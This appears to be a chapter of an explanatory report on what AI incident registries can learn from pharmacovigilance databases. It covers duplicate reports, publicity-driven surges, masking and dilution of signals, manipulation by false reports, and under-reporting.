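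Even people can't always tell whether two reports are duplicates. The doctor and a second checker agreed with a kappa of 0.67, and some pairs on the authorities' lists don't contain enough information in VigiBase for anyone to recognise them. National agencies remove details such as names before they share a report, and those details are some of the best evidence that two reports match. An AI registry that protects the privacy of the people who report to it will face the same trade-off.

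The old vigiMatch performed worst in countries whose medicines differ from the global pattern. One African country had 19,042 reports in VigiBase. The program marked 42,933 pairs of them as duplicates, and removing the supposed copies would have left 13,363 reports. The doctor checked 15 of these pairs and found no duplicates. The program measured a drug's rarity by worldwide figures, so two patients on a drug common in that country but rare elsewhere looked like the same patient. Mass treatment campaigns made this worse because many people received the same drug on the same dates. The new version uses each country's own reporting rates. It marked 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 checked were duplicates.

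AI registries would probably make the same mistake with a system that is rare worldwide but common in one place, such as a benefits algorithm used by a single government. Hundreds of families could each have lost their own money, yet all report the same system, harm and country.

### How common are duplicates?

Estimates of how many reports are duplicates depend heavily on the matching rule. The matching program that Panajotovikj and Mestres used removed about 7% of reports from VigiBase, 15% from VAERS and 23% from FAERS. It required every field to agree, but allowed one missing entry or one wrong character in the reactions, the illness treated or the drug's suspected role. It also treated a field that was empty in both reports as matching, whereas vigiMatch does not count missing information towards a match. Sparse reports of different cases could therefore match, so some of the removed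 reports may not have been duplicates.

*Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) reviews 58 publications and guidelines, only five of which measured how common duplicates are. In one, an estimated 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, but only about half of the reports contained enough information to be checked. National shares of duplicates ranged from 0.7% in Spain to 15% in Austria and the Czech Republic. In FAERS, 66% to 87% of the reports taken from published articles in early 2021 were duplicates. Drug companies have to report cases they find in medical journals, so one article can lead several makers of the same drug to report the same patient.

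The duplicate sets that Janiczak and colleagues examined had similar origins. Of the duplicates, 42% came from other regulators' data and 34% from the medical literature. Among the other reports, each of these sources accounted for 11%. Rules that require companies to pass on what they learn create many of the copies. AI laws could easily create duplicates too if the developer of a model, the company that built a product on it and the hospital that bought the product all have to report the same injury.

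Kiguba and colleagues recommend giving each case one worldwide number that stays the same whenever someone forwards the report. This takes little effort and works well against forwarded copies, but it doesn't catch the duplicate when the son and his sister send separate reports, since neither knows the other's number.

### Reports, incidents and variants

Whether two reports are duplicates depends on what the registry counts. The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents, and its founders added a third level, the variant. Paeth and colleagues define a variant as an incident that has the same causes as a known one, produces similar harm and involves the same systems.

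The accounts from the son, his sister and the local paper all concern one incident. If the same chatbot gives the same advice to a stranger in another city, that is a new incident and a variant of the first. An incident registry should count both, because two people were at risk. A vulnerability registry, which records underlying flaws, may need only one entry.

Paeth and colleagues use "multiplicity" to describe how a single system can fail many people in almost the same way. A translation program can repeat a sexist mistake for everyone who enters the same sentence, and a popular chatbot that rarely errs can still mislead thousands of people. Drugs also harm many people in the same way, but drug registries record cases by patient, which usually separates one case from the next. AI incidents have no such natural unit. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, an algorithm helped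 officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. A registry could record this as one incident or as one per family, and the choice would change its statistics enormously.

### Finding the incident that a news report belongs to

Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether a new article describes an incident already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could help, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the database. A language model turned the title and text of each report into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for each incident. The program then ranked the incidents by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each incident's vector points in the same direction as the report's.

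The best model put the right incident among its top three for 98.2% of the test reports. With titles alone, the figure was 77.2%, and with a traditional search based on shared words it was 58.4%. Russo and colleagues also tested adding training reports in date order to imitate a growing database. The figure dipped to 88.3% partway through and was 95.3% with all the training data.

Checking three candidates instead of 815 saves an editor a good deal of time. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new one. For the first report of a new incident, it would still produce a ranked list, and every entry would be wrong. A registry would need a similarity score below which the program suggests a new incident, and would have to test that threshold separately. Matching was also easier in the test than in real work because the editors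 had already written descriptions of all the incidents, possibly after reading the test reports.

Text similarity works much less well without such help. When Janiczak and colleagues tested it on the written accounts in drug reports, a similarity threshold of 0.72 flagged 96% of duplicate pairs, but also 6% of random pairs. If those rates applied to the fictitious registry, the program would find 4,800 of the 5,000 duplicate pairs, along with about three million false ones. Within a single safety review, where all the reports concern similar drugs and reactions, a threshold of 0.76 flagged 92% of the duplicates but also 30% of the other pairs. Similarity can help choose candidates after blocking, but it isn't safe to merge reports based on similarity alone.

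According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds the ten events on file most similar to a new one, then uses a language model to decide whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the monitor creates a new entry.

The news service behind the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, however, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on the monitor's totals, because articles about an incident may appear months or years afterwards. A death linked to a chatbot might reach the news when the family sues, again when a judge rules, and again when the company settles. If the language model fails to connect the articles, one death becomes three entries. This would inflate the counts most for incidents that lead to long court cases,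 and those incidents are often the most serious. Some entries instead cover many incidents, because a single article about a trend can combine them.

### Copies, victims and lookalikes

A program designed to make a harm look common can avoid record linkage quite easily by changing the fields used for matching. Suppose it rewrites one invented story about system A 40 times, with a new date and country each time. Any two of these reports agree on the version and the harm but disagree on the date and country, which gives them a score of 2.6 and a calculated probability of being duplicates below 0.1%.

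Text similarity might still catch the 40 stories, since their plot is the same, but people who really lost data to one fault would also tell similar stories. Many of them may have asked a chatbot to write the complaint, which would make even their wording alike. Drug safety has a small version of this problem. The false matches that Kreimeyer and colleagues examined included 13 reports that used the same text for several different patients, with only the patient's number changed.

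To recognise an automated reporter, a registry therefore needs evidence from outside the report's narrative, such as the account that sent it, the time it arrived or a chat log that the developer can confirm. This evidence also has limits, because a law firm may send 40 true reports from one account and a careful fabricator may spread false reports across many.

Reports of separate incidents can also look like duplicates. Suppose a bad update to system A deletes the files of eight people in one country on the afternoon of its release. Their reports agree on version, date, harm and country, so each pair scores 16.8, which supposedly means a 92% chance that the two are duplicates. If a program merges all eight, the registry counts one victim instead of eight, and the signal disappears when it is most useful. Vaccination campaigns cause the same problem in drug safety, because many people of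 similar age receive the same vaccine on the same day.

Judging rarity by the right comparison group helped vigiMatch in Africa, and it is the remedy here too. If 30% of the reports about the new version give the day of its release, agreement on that date should add log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or 1.6 points, instead of 6.5. The score falls to 11.9 and the probability to 28%. A person could then look for details that distinguish the eight users, such as the names of the deleted folders.

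Software flaws are easier to compare. When several people run the same scanner on the same code, as has happened with curl, their reports may name the same file and function and contain inputs that trigger the same crash. A maintainer can fix the flaw in the first report and then try the inputs from the others. If those inputs no longer cause a crash, the reports probably describe the same flaw. The test doesn't show whether the senders found the flaw independently, though, and only independent reports add evidence.

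News articles need similar caution, because five articles about one incident may all repeat one agency story. When Mengesha and colleagues described the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. The number of articles about an incident therefore depends more on press coverage and the contributors' diligence than on how well the facts are established.

### Merge, leave or ask?

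Wrongly merging separate reports is usually worse than missing duplicates. If the registry misses the copies among system A's 40 reports, it raises a false flag, and staff spend a fifth of their weekly reading on it. They will probably notice the repetition once they read the reports side by side. If a program wrongly merges the eight victims' reports about the bad update, no flag appears and staff have no reason to look. During a flood, however, staff don't have time to check many false flags either.

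A registry can turn this judgement into a threshold. If a wrong merge does *W* units of harm and a missed duplicate does *M*, merging is the better choice when the probability of a duplicate is above W ÷ (W + M). If wrong merges are four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%, which corresponds to a score of 15.3 in the fictitious registry, so the pair that scored 12.4 would stay separate. Fellegi and Sunter also provided for a middle band of uncertain pairs that people check, and staff time limits how wide it can be.

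The right threshold depends on the task. Janiczak and colleagues argue that for statistical screening, removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than not removing them at all, but that staff who evaluate a signal can tolerate very few errors. A registry that deletes suspected duplicates has to choose one threshold for both tasks and can't change it later for the reports it has deleted. At the precision the new vigiMatch achieves for drugs, 46 of every 100 merged pairs would be mistakes.

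Deleting a duplicate loses information even when the match is correct. Janiczak and colleagues found that the reports gave different specific outcomes in 94 of the 222 duplicate sets coded as serious. One report might mention a hospital stay, and another might add that the patient's life was in danger. Janiczak and colleagues know of no published research on which report to keep for the statistics.

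Drug databases generally link duplicates. Kiguba and colleagues describe a practice in which staff choose or create a master report that lists the numbers of all the others. The others stay on file so that someone can check the decision, but analysts don't count them. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* describes an automated version, which makes the most complete report the master and labels the rest "suspected" duplicates. Every report in a group has to match every other one. This prevents chains in which report 1 resembles report 2 and report 2 resembles report 3, although 1 and 3 have little in common.

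An AI registry would benefit from several kinds of link, because it needs to count different things:

| Link between reports | Example | What the registry can then count |
|---|---|---|
| Same incident | Son, sister and local paper | Incidents, for the PRR and similar statistics |
| Same flaw | Eight users hit by one bad update | Problems that a developer has to fix |
| Same sender or tool | Forty stories from one program | Independent sources |

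The links can overlap. The eight users' reports are grouped for the developer who has to withdraw the update, but they still count as eight incidents in the statistics. If a later investigation shows that two of the users were the same person, staff can add a link. If a link proves wrong, they can remove it without losing a report.

Links also let an analyst calculate a result with and without suspected duplicates. The FDA's public data service marks suspected duplicates, and *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, an analysis of prostate cancer drugs, repeated its calculations without the marked reports. For system A, the PRR would be 4.75 with every report and about 1.0 with one report per incident. The flag would then depend entirely on whether the eight groups are correct, which a member of staff could check in an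 afternoon.

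## Can a surge of reports create false signals or hide real ones?

Removing duplicates doesn't help when one news broadcast prompts many people to report their own separate experiences. Drug safety specialists call this stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, litigation or an official warning rather than by more harm. Publicity can distort the PRR because people who have just heard about one side effect tend to report that one, which changes the shares that the PRR compares. The PRR would barely change if publicity raised all reports about a product by the same proportion.

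### A change of antidepressant on television

In 2017 New Zealand's government drug agency, Pharmac, moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers published three critical articles in February and April 2018. From September to November the country's most-watched television news programme broadcast four items, in which patients said the new version had harmed them. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national monitoring centre received 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 during the newspaper coverage and 79.25 during the television coverage.

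They also compared symptoms mentioned on television with unmentioned symptoms that had been equally rare before the coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which were mentioned, rose from two in the five months before any coverage to 24 a month. Their share of reports rose from about 7% to 30%, a change large enough to affect a PRR. Reports of dizziness, which was not mentioned, also rose, from one in five months to seven a month.

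MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. But some people may have had real problems and learned from the news where to report them, and the counts can't exclude this. During the television coverage the centre received 317 reports, fewer than one for every 100 patients who had switched. Stimulated reports can therefore be true, and a registry that discards them may lose the first good evidence of a fault.

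An AI registry would probably see something like the nocebo effect in reports of distress after conversations with a companion chatbot, because expecting distress can contribute to it. A broadcast about agents deleting files can't cause deletions in the same way, but it can lead people to blame an agent for files they misplaced.

### Semaglutide and panic attacks

In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began a safety review of semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and related drugs after an alert from Iceland. The US regulator ran a parallel evaluation and found no evidence that these drugs cause suicidal thoughts. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi-Zahabi and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to reports of panic attacks in FAERS, the US database. They compared semaglutide with dulaglutide, a drug of the same class, and with empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that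 works differently.

| Panic attacks per 10,000 reports | 2018–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 6.7 | 42.0 |
| Dulaglutide | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Empagliflozin | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| All other drugs | 14.3 | 12.9 |

For semaglutide, this works out to about 10 reports in the first five years and 77 in the next two. Over the whole period, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) against dulaglutide was 5.08. It fell to 2.82 when Melamed and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the reason for treatment, and to 1.38 when they also excluded reports that arrived after June 2023.

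Publicity is a plausible explanation, and the smaller rise for dulaglutide fits it. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a "ripple effect", in which attention to one drug raises reports about others in its class, as happened with other statins after cerivastatin left the market. But semaglutide's users changed too, since many more people began taking it to lose weight. The last ratio has a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.75, which is compatible with either no link or a substantial one. Randomised trials don't settle the question either. They recorded three panic attacks among 2,116 people on semaglutide and two among 1,261 on placebo.

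### Reports filed by lawyers

Litigation can distort a database of drug reports, as it did with isotretinoin. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) examined FAERS reports from 2003 to 2011 and found 2,214 cases of inflammatory bowel disease in people who took the drug for acne. Physicians filed 132 of these cases and lawyers filed 1,944 (87.8%), though lawyers filed only 3.6% of all reports in the database. By the study's measure, the lawyers' reports inflated the signal by a factor of 5.82.

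*Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,278 such reports between 2004 and 2024. About 86% of them arrived from 2009 to 2014, after a series of lawsuits, and fewer than ten a year have arrived since 2018. Yet the ROR over the full 20 years is still 579. Old reports stay in the database, so a cumulative ratio can remain high long after a surge ends. *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray and colleagues, 2025) followed patients in medical records and found no increase in risk.

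Deleting the lawyers' reports wouldn't remove this signal. It would leave 795 reports and lower the PRR from 558 to about 90, according to a rough calculation from the published counts. Some of the remaining reports may have come from clients law firms had recruited, and others from doctors who had heard about the lawsuits.

A second database isn't necessarily an independent check. Chen and colleagues found an even higher ROR, 831, in Europe's EudraVigilance. They regard agreement between the databases as support for their findings in general, though not for this one. But 63% of EudraVigilance's isotretinoin reports come from outside the European Economic Area, so both databases probably contain many of the same American cases.

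### The COVID-19 vaccines

The largest surge came with the COVID-19 vaccines. According to *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals*, EMA processed about 1.7 million vaccine reports in 2021. That is nearly as many as EudraVigilance received in 2025 for all marketed medicines. Much of the surge reflected how widely the vaccines were used, since the European Union administered more than 750 million doses in the first 12 months. But people without medical training also sent a larger share of the reports, 57.3% for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 compared with 33% for other vaccines, according to *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

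The surge raised a new concern that reports about COVID-19 vaccines might hide signals about other products. In *An Exploratory Study of the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Spontaneous Reporting*, Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023) suspected that the number of reports had affected the statistics EMA routinely uses. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast *Drug Safety Matters*, the FDA had noticed the reverse problem at the start of the vaccination campaign, when reports about older drugs were delaying early signals for the vaccines.

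A surge may also divert reporters' attention from other products. In Germany, reports about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) fell between 2021 and 2022. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* suggests, as a possible explanation, that people were reporting reactions to vaccines instead.

### Do reports peak early in a product's life?

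A new product may attract many reports just because it is new. According to the Weber effect, reports about a drug peak one to two years after its launch, then decline as doctors lose interest in reporting familiar reactions. If this pattern held generally, a new AI system would likely look worse in a registry during its first years than an older one with the same faults.

The pattern doesn't hold for every drug. *Diverging Safety Signals* followed three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle disease, and found the pattern only for nusinersen. Reports for nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year and then fell by about 16% a year. National rules can also change the timing. In Japan, drug company representatives visit doctors every two to four weeks during the first six months after a drug's launch, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions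 in Japan*. These visits may cause reports to arrive earlier.

An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in harm. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used data on the arthritis drug iguratimod from a programme meant to cover every patient, so it could calculate how often reactions occurred. The rate was highest just after launch and fell after the company introduced safety measures. The worst faults in a new AI system could easily appear in its first weeks too, before the developer fixes them. In that case, a registry that dismissed the early reports as a Weber effect would ignore the most dangerous period.

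Even a true Weber effect would distort raw counts more than ratios, which change only if people report some harms more eagerly than others.

### How few false reports create a signal?

The fictitious registry holds 10,000 reports, of which 200, or 2%, say that an agent deleted user data. Take system D, with 500 reports, ten of which mention deletions. Its share is also 2%, so its PRR is 1.0. Now someone sends 11 false reports that system D deleted their data:

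PRR = (21 ÷ 511) ÷ (190 ÷ 9,500) = 0.0411 ÷ 0.02 = 2.05

Chi-squared is 10.5, the lower bound of the ROR is 1.3 and the lower bound of the information component (IC) is 0.20. The pair therefore passes the usual tests for all three measures, although the false reports make up only about 0.1% of the registry. Some tests need even fewer:

| Test | False reports needed to flag system D |
|---|---|
| ROR, lower bound above 1 | 7 |
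| IC, lower bound above 0 | 9 |
| PRR of at least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 | 11 |
| Empirical Bayes estimate, lower bound of at least 2 | about 25 |

The last figure uses the weights assumed earlier for that method. A stricter test requires more false reports, but a program can write 25 almost as easily as seven.

False reports can more easily create a signal for a little-used system. System B has five reports, one of which mentions a deletion. Two false reports of deletions would bring the count to three, the usual minimum for a signal, and raise the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) above 20. Shrinkage reduces the estimate, but the lower bound of the information component (IC) still ends up above zero because the formula corrects for chance, not for false reports.

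### Masking

Masking occurs when many reports of a harm about one product hide another product's signal for the same harm. Suppose that system B becomes notorious and 2,000 people report that it deleted their data. Nothing changes for system A, which still has 40 deletion reports among 500. But the comparison group now contains 2,160 deletions among 11,500 reports:

PRR for system A = (40 ÷ 500) ÷ (2,160 ÷ 11,500) = 0.08 ÷ 0.188 = 0.43

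Before the surge of reports about system B, system A's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for data deletion was 4.75. Now system A seems to delete data less often than other systems, and no flag appears. A much smaller surge would have hidden the signal too, because 230 reports about system B are enough to bring system A's PRR below 2, even if every report is true.

The surge also affects harms that its reports don't mention. System B's 2,000 reports enlarge the comparison group for these harms without adding any cases, so other systems' PRRs for them rise by 21% (11,500 ÷ 9,500). A system-harm pair with a PRR of 1.7 would reach 2.06 and could be flagged, so a surge that hides a real signal can also create a false one elsewhere.

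To undo the masking, an analyst leaves out the new reports about system B and repeats the calculation:

PRR for system A = (40 ÷ 500) ÷ (160 ÷ 9,500) = 4.75

Leaving out system B's five older reports as well would make it 4.78. For each harm, an analyst who doesn't know which product is responsible can have a computer leave out the system with the most reports of it. For 200 harms, the 200 extra calculations take no noticeable time.

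### Dilution

Dilution also hides a signal, but with reports about the product itself. It takes only 500 complaints about system A's clumsy prose to halve its PRR, and 5,000 push it well below 1:

PRR = (40 ÷ 5,500) ÷ (160 ÷ 9,500) = 0.0073 ÷ 0.0168 = 0.43

The result is the same as with 2,000 reports about system B, but leaving out other systems doesn't help here. The analyst has to leave out the complaints about prose for every system, so someone must decide which harms are trivial, and that decision can be wrong. Excluding milder reports also hid a known effect of pembrolizumab on the heart.

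Dilution takes more reports than masking. System A's PRR stays above 2 until it has received 688 trivial complaints. But a popular product could collect that many in a day if its developer added a button that sends complaints straight to the registry.

### Unmasking in drug databases

Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, found 974 new flags in EudraVigilance, including true ones, after removing the product with the largest masking effect, but concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. AI registries are probably more vulnerable to masking because they are much smaller and most of their cells are nearly empty. In the fictitious registry, one notorious system accounts for a sixth of all reports.

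Masking can be severe for a single harm even in a very large database. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, in 20.7 million FAERS reports. They chose 34 control drugs, such as antihistamines, that have no plausible link to the condition and should have had an ROR of about 1, but the median was 0.16. Bone and HIV drugs involved in lawsuits had attracted so many reports of osteonecrosis that other drugs looked unusually safe. Removing all reports that named one of these bone or HIV drugs as a suspect raised the median to 0.38. Removing the steroids known to cause osteonecrosis raised it to 0.44.

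This unmasking had drawbacks. The first step alone removed 58% of the cases. It also produced 43 new flags, mostly for drugs given to patients at risk of osteonecrosis for other reasons, such as cancer or steroid treatment. Two earlier flags disappeared because their cases came from reports that also named one of the removed drugs. An AI registry would have the same difficulty with a report that names both an agent and the language model behind it, since removing the model's reports would remove that one too.

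Researchers have also proposed ways to choose what to remove. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) describes a program that finds unusually influential drugs and reactions, then runs the analysis both with and without them. Running both is sensible because the original results are still available if the removal was a mistake. Ferrajolo (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, found that the effect of removing vaccines from children's reports depended on how often people report the reaction after vaccination. She recommends removing vaccines when studying typical vaccine reactions, and analysing age groups separately.

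It is hard to know how many signals remain hidden. *A stratification method based on clustering* counts a known side effect as masked if the statistics fail to flag it. That probably overstates the amount of masking, because one can also go unflagged when few people report it.

### Analysing reporters separately

A registry can calculate its ratios separately for each type of reporter, which can change them greatly. For osteonecrosis with the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, Qi and colleagues calculated an ROR of 157.9 from all reports, but 6.33 from those of health professionals alone. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 American cases, and health professionals only 148. The lower figure is much closer to the results from Canada (6.24, from only three cases) and Japan (10.5, from 18 cases), where lawyers file few reports.

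Excluding the reports labelled as coming from lawyers would have achieved much less. Without those reports, 46 of the 47 drugs that Qi and colleagues had flagged for osteonecrosis were still flagged. The label misses reports from people recruited by a law firm who file as consumers, and reports that give no occupation. Restricting the analysis to reports from health professionals excludes these, but it also excludes reports from genuine patients. The sickle-cell drug glutamine lost its flag because consumers had sent all 22 of its cases, which doesn't show whether the flag was false.

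AI registries have no obvious equivalent of the physicians who report drug reactions. Security researchers may report software flaws reliably, but users are often the only witnesses when a chatbot gives dangerous advice in private. A registry that counted only expert reports would miss many of those cases.

### Leaving out one source, or counting each sender once

Another approach is to recalculate the PRR leaving out one sender at a time. Suppose someone sends 20 false deletion reports about system D, raising its PRR to 2.9. If all 20 came from one account, leaving it out returns the PRR to 1.0, but if they came from 20 accounts, leaving out any one of them only lowers it to 2.8.

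Counting independent reporters instead of reports goes further. Each sender counts only once for a given system and harm, so repeating a complaint from the same account has no effect. But if a law firm filed reports for 40 people who really lost data to system A, those reports would count as one. System A's PRR would then drop from 4.75 to 0.13 if its other reports all came from different people. A registry could avoid this by counting the clients separately, if the firm identifies them.

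### Comparing only similar products

Comparing a drug only with similar ones reduces the effect of differences between their users, but the choice of comparison can affect the result as much as the drug itself does. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) for semaglutide and panic attacks was 5.08 against dulaglutide but 1.85 against all other drugs, because panic attacks make up a much smaller share of reports for dulaglutide than of reports in the whole database.

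A narrow comparison can also make masking worse. Among reports about people with HIV, 94% of the osteonecrosis cases named tenofovir disoproxil or a drug sold in combination with it. Other HIV drugs therefore looked harmless when Qi and colleagues compared drugs only within this group. Stavudine, an older drug, had an ROR of 0.43, which rose to 3.83 after they removed the reports that named the HIV drugs involved in litigation.

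The same would happen if the fictitious registry compared system A only with other agents. That comparison gave a PRR of 0.48 before the surge. If system B is also an agent, its 2,000 reports lower the PRR to 0.11. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* describes a similar imbalance. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports on its drug class, so the study also compared it with all medicines given to children. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, which suggests that its large share of the reports hadn't hidden one.

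Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using restricted comparisons as a check. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* notes that earlier studies of narrower comparisons, almost all about vaccines, found that such comparisons missed more real signals.

### Using only reports from before the publicity

A signal that appeared before anyone publicised it can't be a product of the publicity. Gupta, Teasell and colleagues (2026), in *Alopecia Risk With GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, found a signal for hair loss with semaglutide in reports from 2022, with a reporting odds ratio of 1.43. The FDA didn't list hair loss as a potential side effect until July 2023. The ratio for 2023 was lower, at 1.07, so an official announcement doesn't always produce a surge. Cutroneo and colleagues note that in recent studies, researchers consider publicity less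 of a problem for signal detection than they did in earlier ones.

Using only earlier reports leaves less data. Suppose a system has 20 deletion reports in ten weeks, twice the expected ten. The lower bound of its IC is 0.21, so it is flagged. If a news story appeared after week 5 and the analyst uses only the reports from before it, about ten remain, against five expected. The ratio is still 2, but the lower bound falls to −0.15, so the system is no longer flagged. A product that was famous from its first day may have no earlier period to use.

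An analyst can instead plot the ratio week by week. A rise that begins just after a broadcast suggests publicity, and one that begins just after a software release suggests a fault. If the release was also major news, the plot can't show which caused the rise.

### Deliberate manipulation

There is little published evidence that anyone has deliberately flooded a drug database to change its statistics. The lawyers' reports come closest, but many of them may describe real patients, and the lawyers' aim was probably to win cases. Automated reporters make manipulation cheaper, and several groups could gain from it:

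- A competitor could create a signal about system D with 11 false reports.
- The developer of system A could hide its own signal with 230 reports of deletions by system B, or by encouraging its users to complain about trivial things.
- Campaigners who sincerely believe that a system is dangerous could ask their supporters to report it, whether or not the supporters have used it.

The developer's second option requires no false statements. A complaint button in the product would be convenient for users, and a registry would have trouble objecting to it.

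A small attack would be difficult to notice. The registry's staff read a fifth of the reports, so if they choose at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that they read fewer than two of the 11 false reports and can't compare them with each other. Once the flag appears, they can read all 21 deletion reports about system D together and have a better chance of spotting the pattern. Masking and dilution take more reports but are safer for the attacker, because no flag appears when they succeed. A registry that routinely leaves out the largest source of each harm would catch the masking, but its staff would have more flags to check.

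### Why not label reports written by AI?

Labelling or rejecting text written by AI works badly as a defence against forged reports because honest people use AI too. Suppose that 100 of the registry's 1,000 weekly reports are forgeries, all written by AI, and that 540 of the 900 honest reporters asked a chatbot for help with the wording. Real detectors make mistakes, but even a perfect one would mark 640 reports, of which only 16% are forgeries. Rejecting them would stop every forgery, but it would also remove 60% of the honest reports.

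Rejecting AI-written reports would also affect some systems more than others. People who let an agent manage their files are probably more likely than most to let a chatbot write their complaint, so this could remove a larger share of the reports of system A deleting files than of reports about a face recognition camera, weakening a real signal.

A rule that asks people to declare their use of AI depends on their honesty, and curl's reporters soon stopped disclosing it. AI use is also a poor indicator of whether a report is true, since the reports to curl improved even though almost every reporter was by then using AI.

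The label may still help staff compare groups of reports. If AI wrote roughly 60% of the reports on most systems but nearly all the recent deletion reports about system D, staff would have a reason to read those deletion reports first, though they couldn't tell from the label alone whether the deletions happened.

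## How much goes unreported, and can it be estimated?

A registry can receive more reports than its staff can read and still miss most of the harm it is meant to record. Under-reporting is the share of real events that never reach a registry. A flood of reports comes from people and programs willing to report, so it doesn't include reports from a woman who doesn't know that a program rejected her job application, or from a man who blames himself for losing a folder that a program deleted. Suppose system A has deleted data for 667 people and 40 of them (6%) have reported it. If a program then files 5,000 reports about other matters, the registry grows by half but still has no reports from the other 627 people.

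### What drug safety has measured

To measure under-reporting, researchers have to find events that nobody reported. In drug safety, they usually monitor a limited group of patients closely, then check how many of the reactions they found had also reached the authorities. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) gathered 43 estimates of under-reporting from 37 studies in 12 countries. In the median estimate, 94% of reactions went unreported, so the authorities heard of about one in 17. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

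Because these estimates vary so much, it is risky to correct for underreporting by multiplying a count. If 94% of deletions go unreported, the 40 reports about system A represent 667 deletions, but the total would be 222 at 82% and 2,000 at 98%. A quarter of the estimates were above 98%, and none of the estimates concerned software.

Serious reactions often go unreported too. In five of the ten studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. But one Australian centre reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so a rate from one place may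 be far off in another.

### Why people don't report

In 1976 the British drug safety specialist William Inman proposed a list of reasons for doctors' silence, which became known as the "seven deadly sins", although published versions contain more than seven. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, checked 65 studies from 36 countries against an extended version of the list. These were the main reasons:

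| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Typical share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, or how | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
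| Insecurity | Doubting that anyone can tell whether the drug was to blame | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal fear | Worry about a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% |

The third column is easy to misread. Ignorance came up in 86.2% of the studies, but in a typical study only 37.8% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. The lack of a form came up in far fewer studies, but in those studies a similar share of respondents cited it.

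Nearly all these studies were surveys, with response rates as low as 16.4%, and none described the people who didn't respond. People too busy to report a side effect probably don't answer surveys either, so the surveys may understate lethargy. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009. Training sessions increase reporting, but the effect fades.

AI removes some of these obstacles. A chatbot can find the form, write the report and reassure someone who is afraid of sounding foolish. But it can't help people who haven't noticed anything went wrong or who have never thought of reporting it. Easier reporting may therefore bring in many more reports from people who already report and few from everyone else.

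Asking people to report more doesn't necessarily work either. Since 2013 the European Union has marked certain medicines with a black triangle to encourage patients and doctors to report any suspected side effect. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared reports to EudraVigilance in the 12 months before and after a medicine was added to the scheme, allowing for changes in the number of patients. Only 11 of 79 substances had enough reports to analyse.

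None of the 11 showed an immediate jump in reporting. Reporting rose gradually for two of the five new medicines, by 10% a month for the hepatitis drug boceprevir and 13% a month for Xgeva, a cancer medicine. The best evidence that the triangle had an effect is that reporting didn't change for Prolia, which contains the same substance as Xgeva but had no triangle. The other six substances were in the scheme because regulators had ordered a safety study. Reports fell for three of them and didn't change significantly for the other three.

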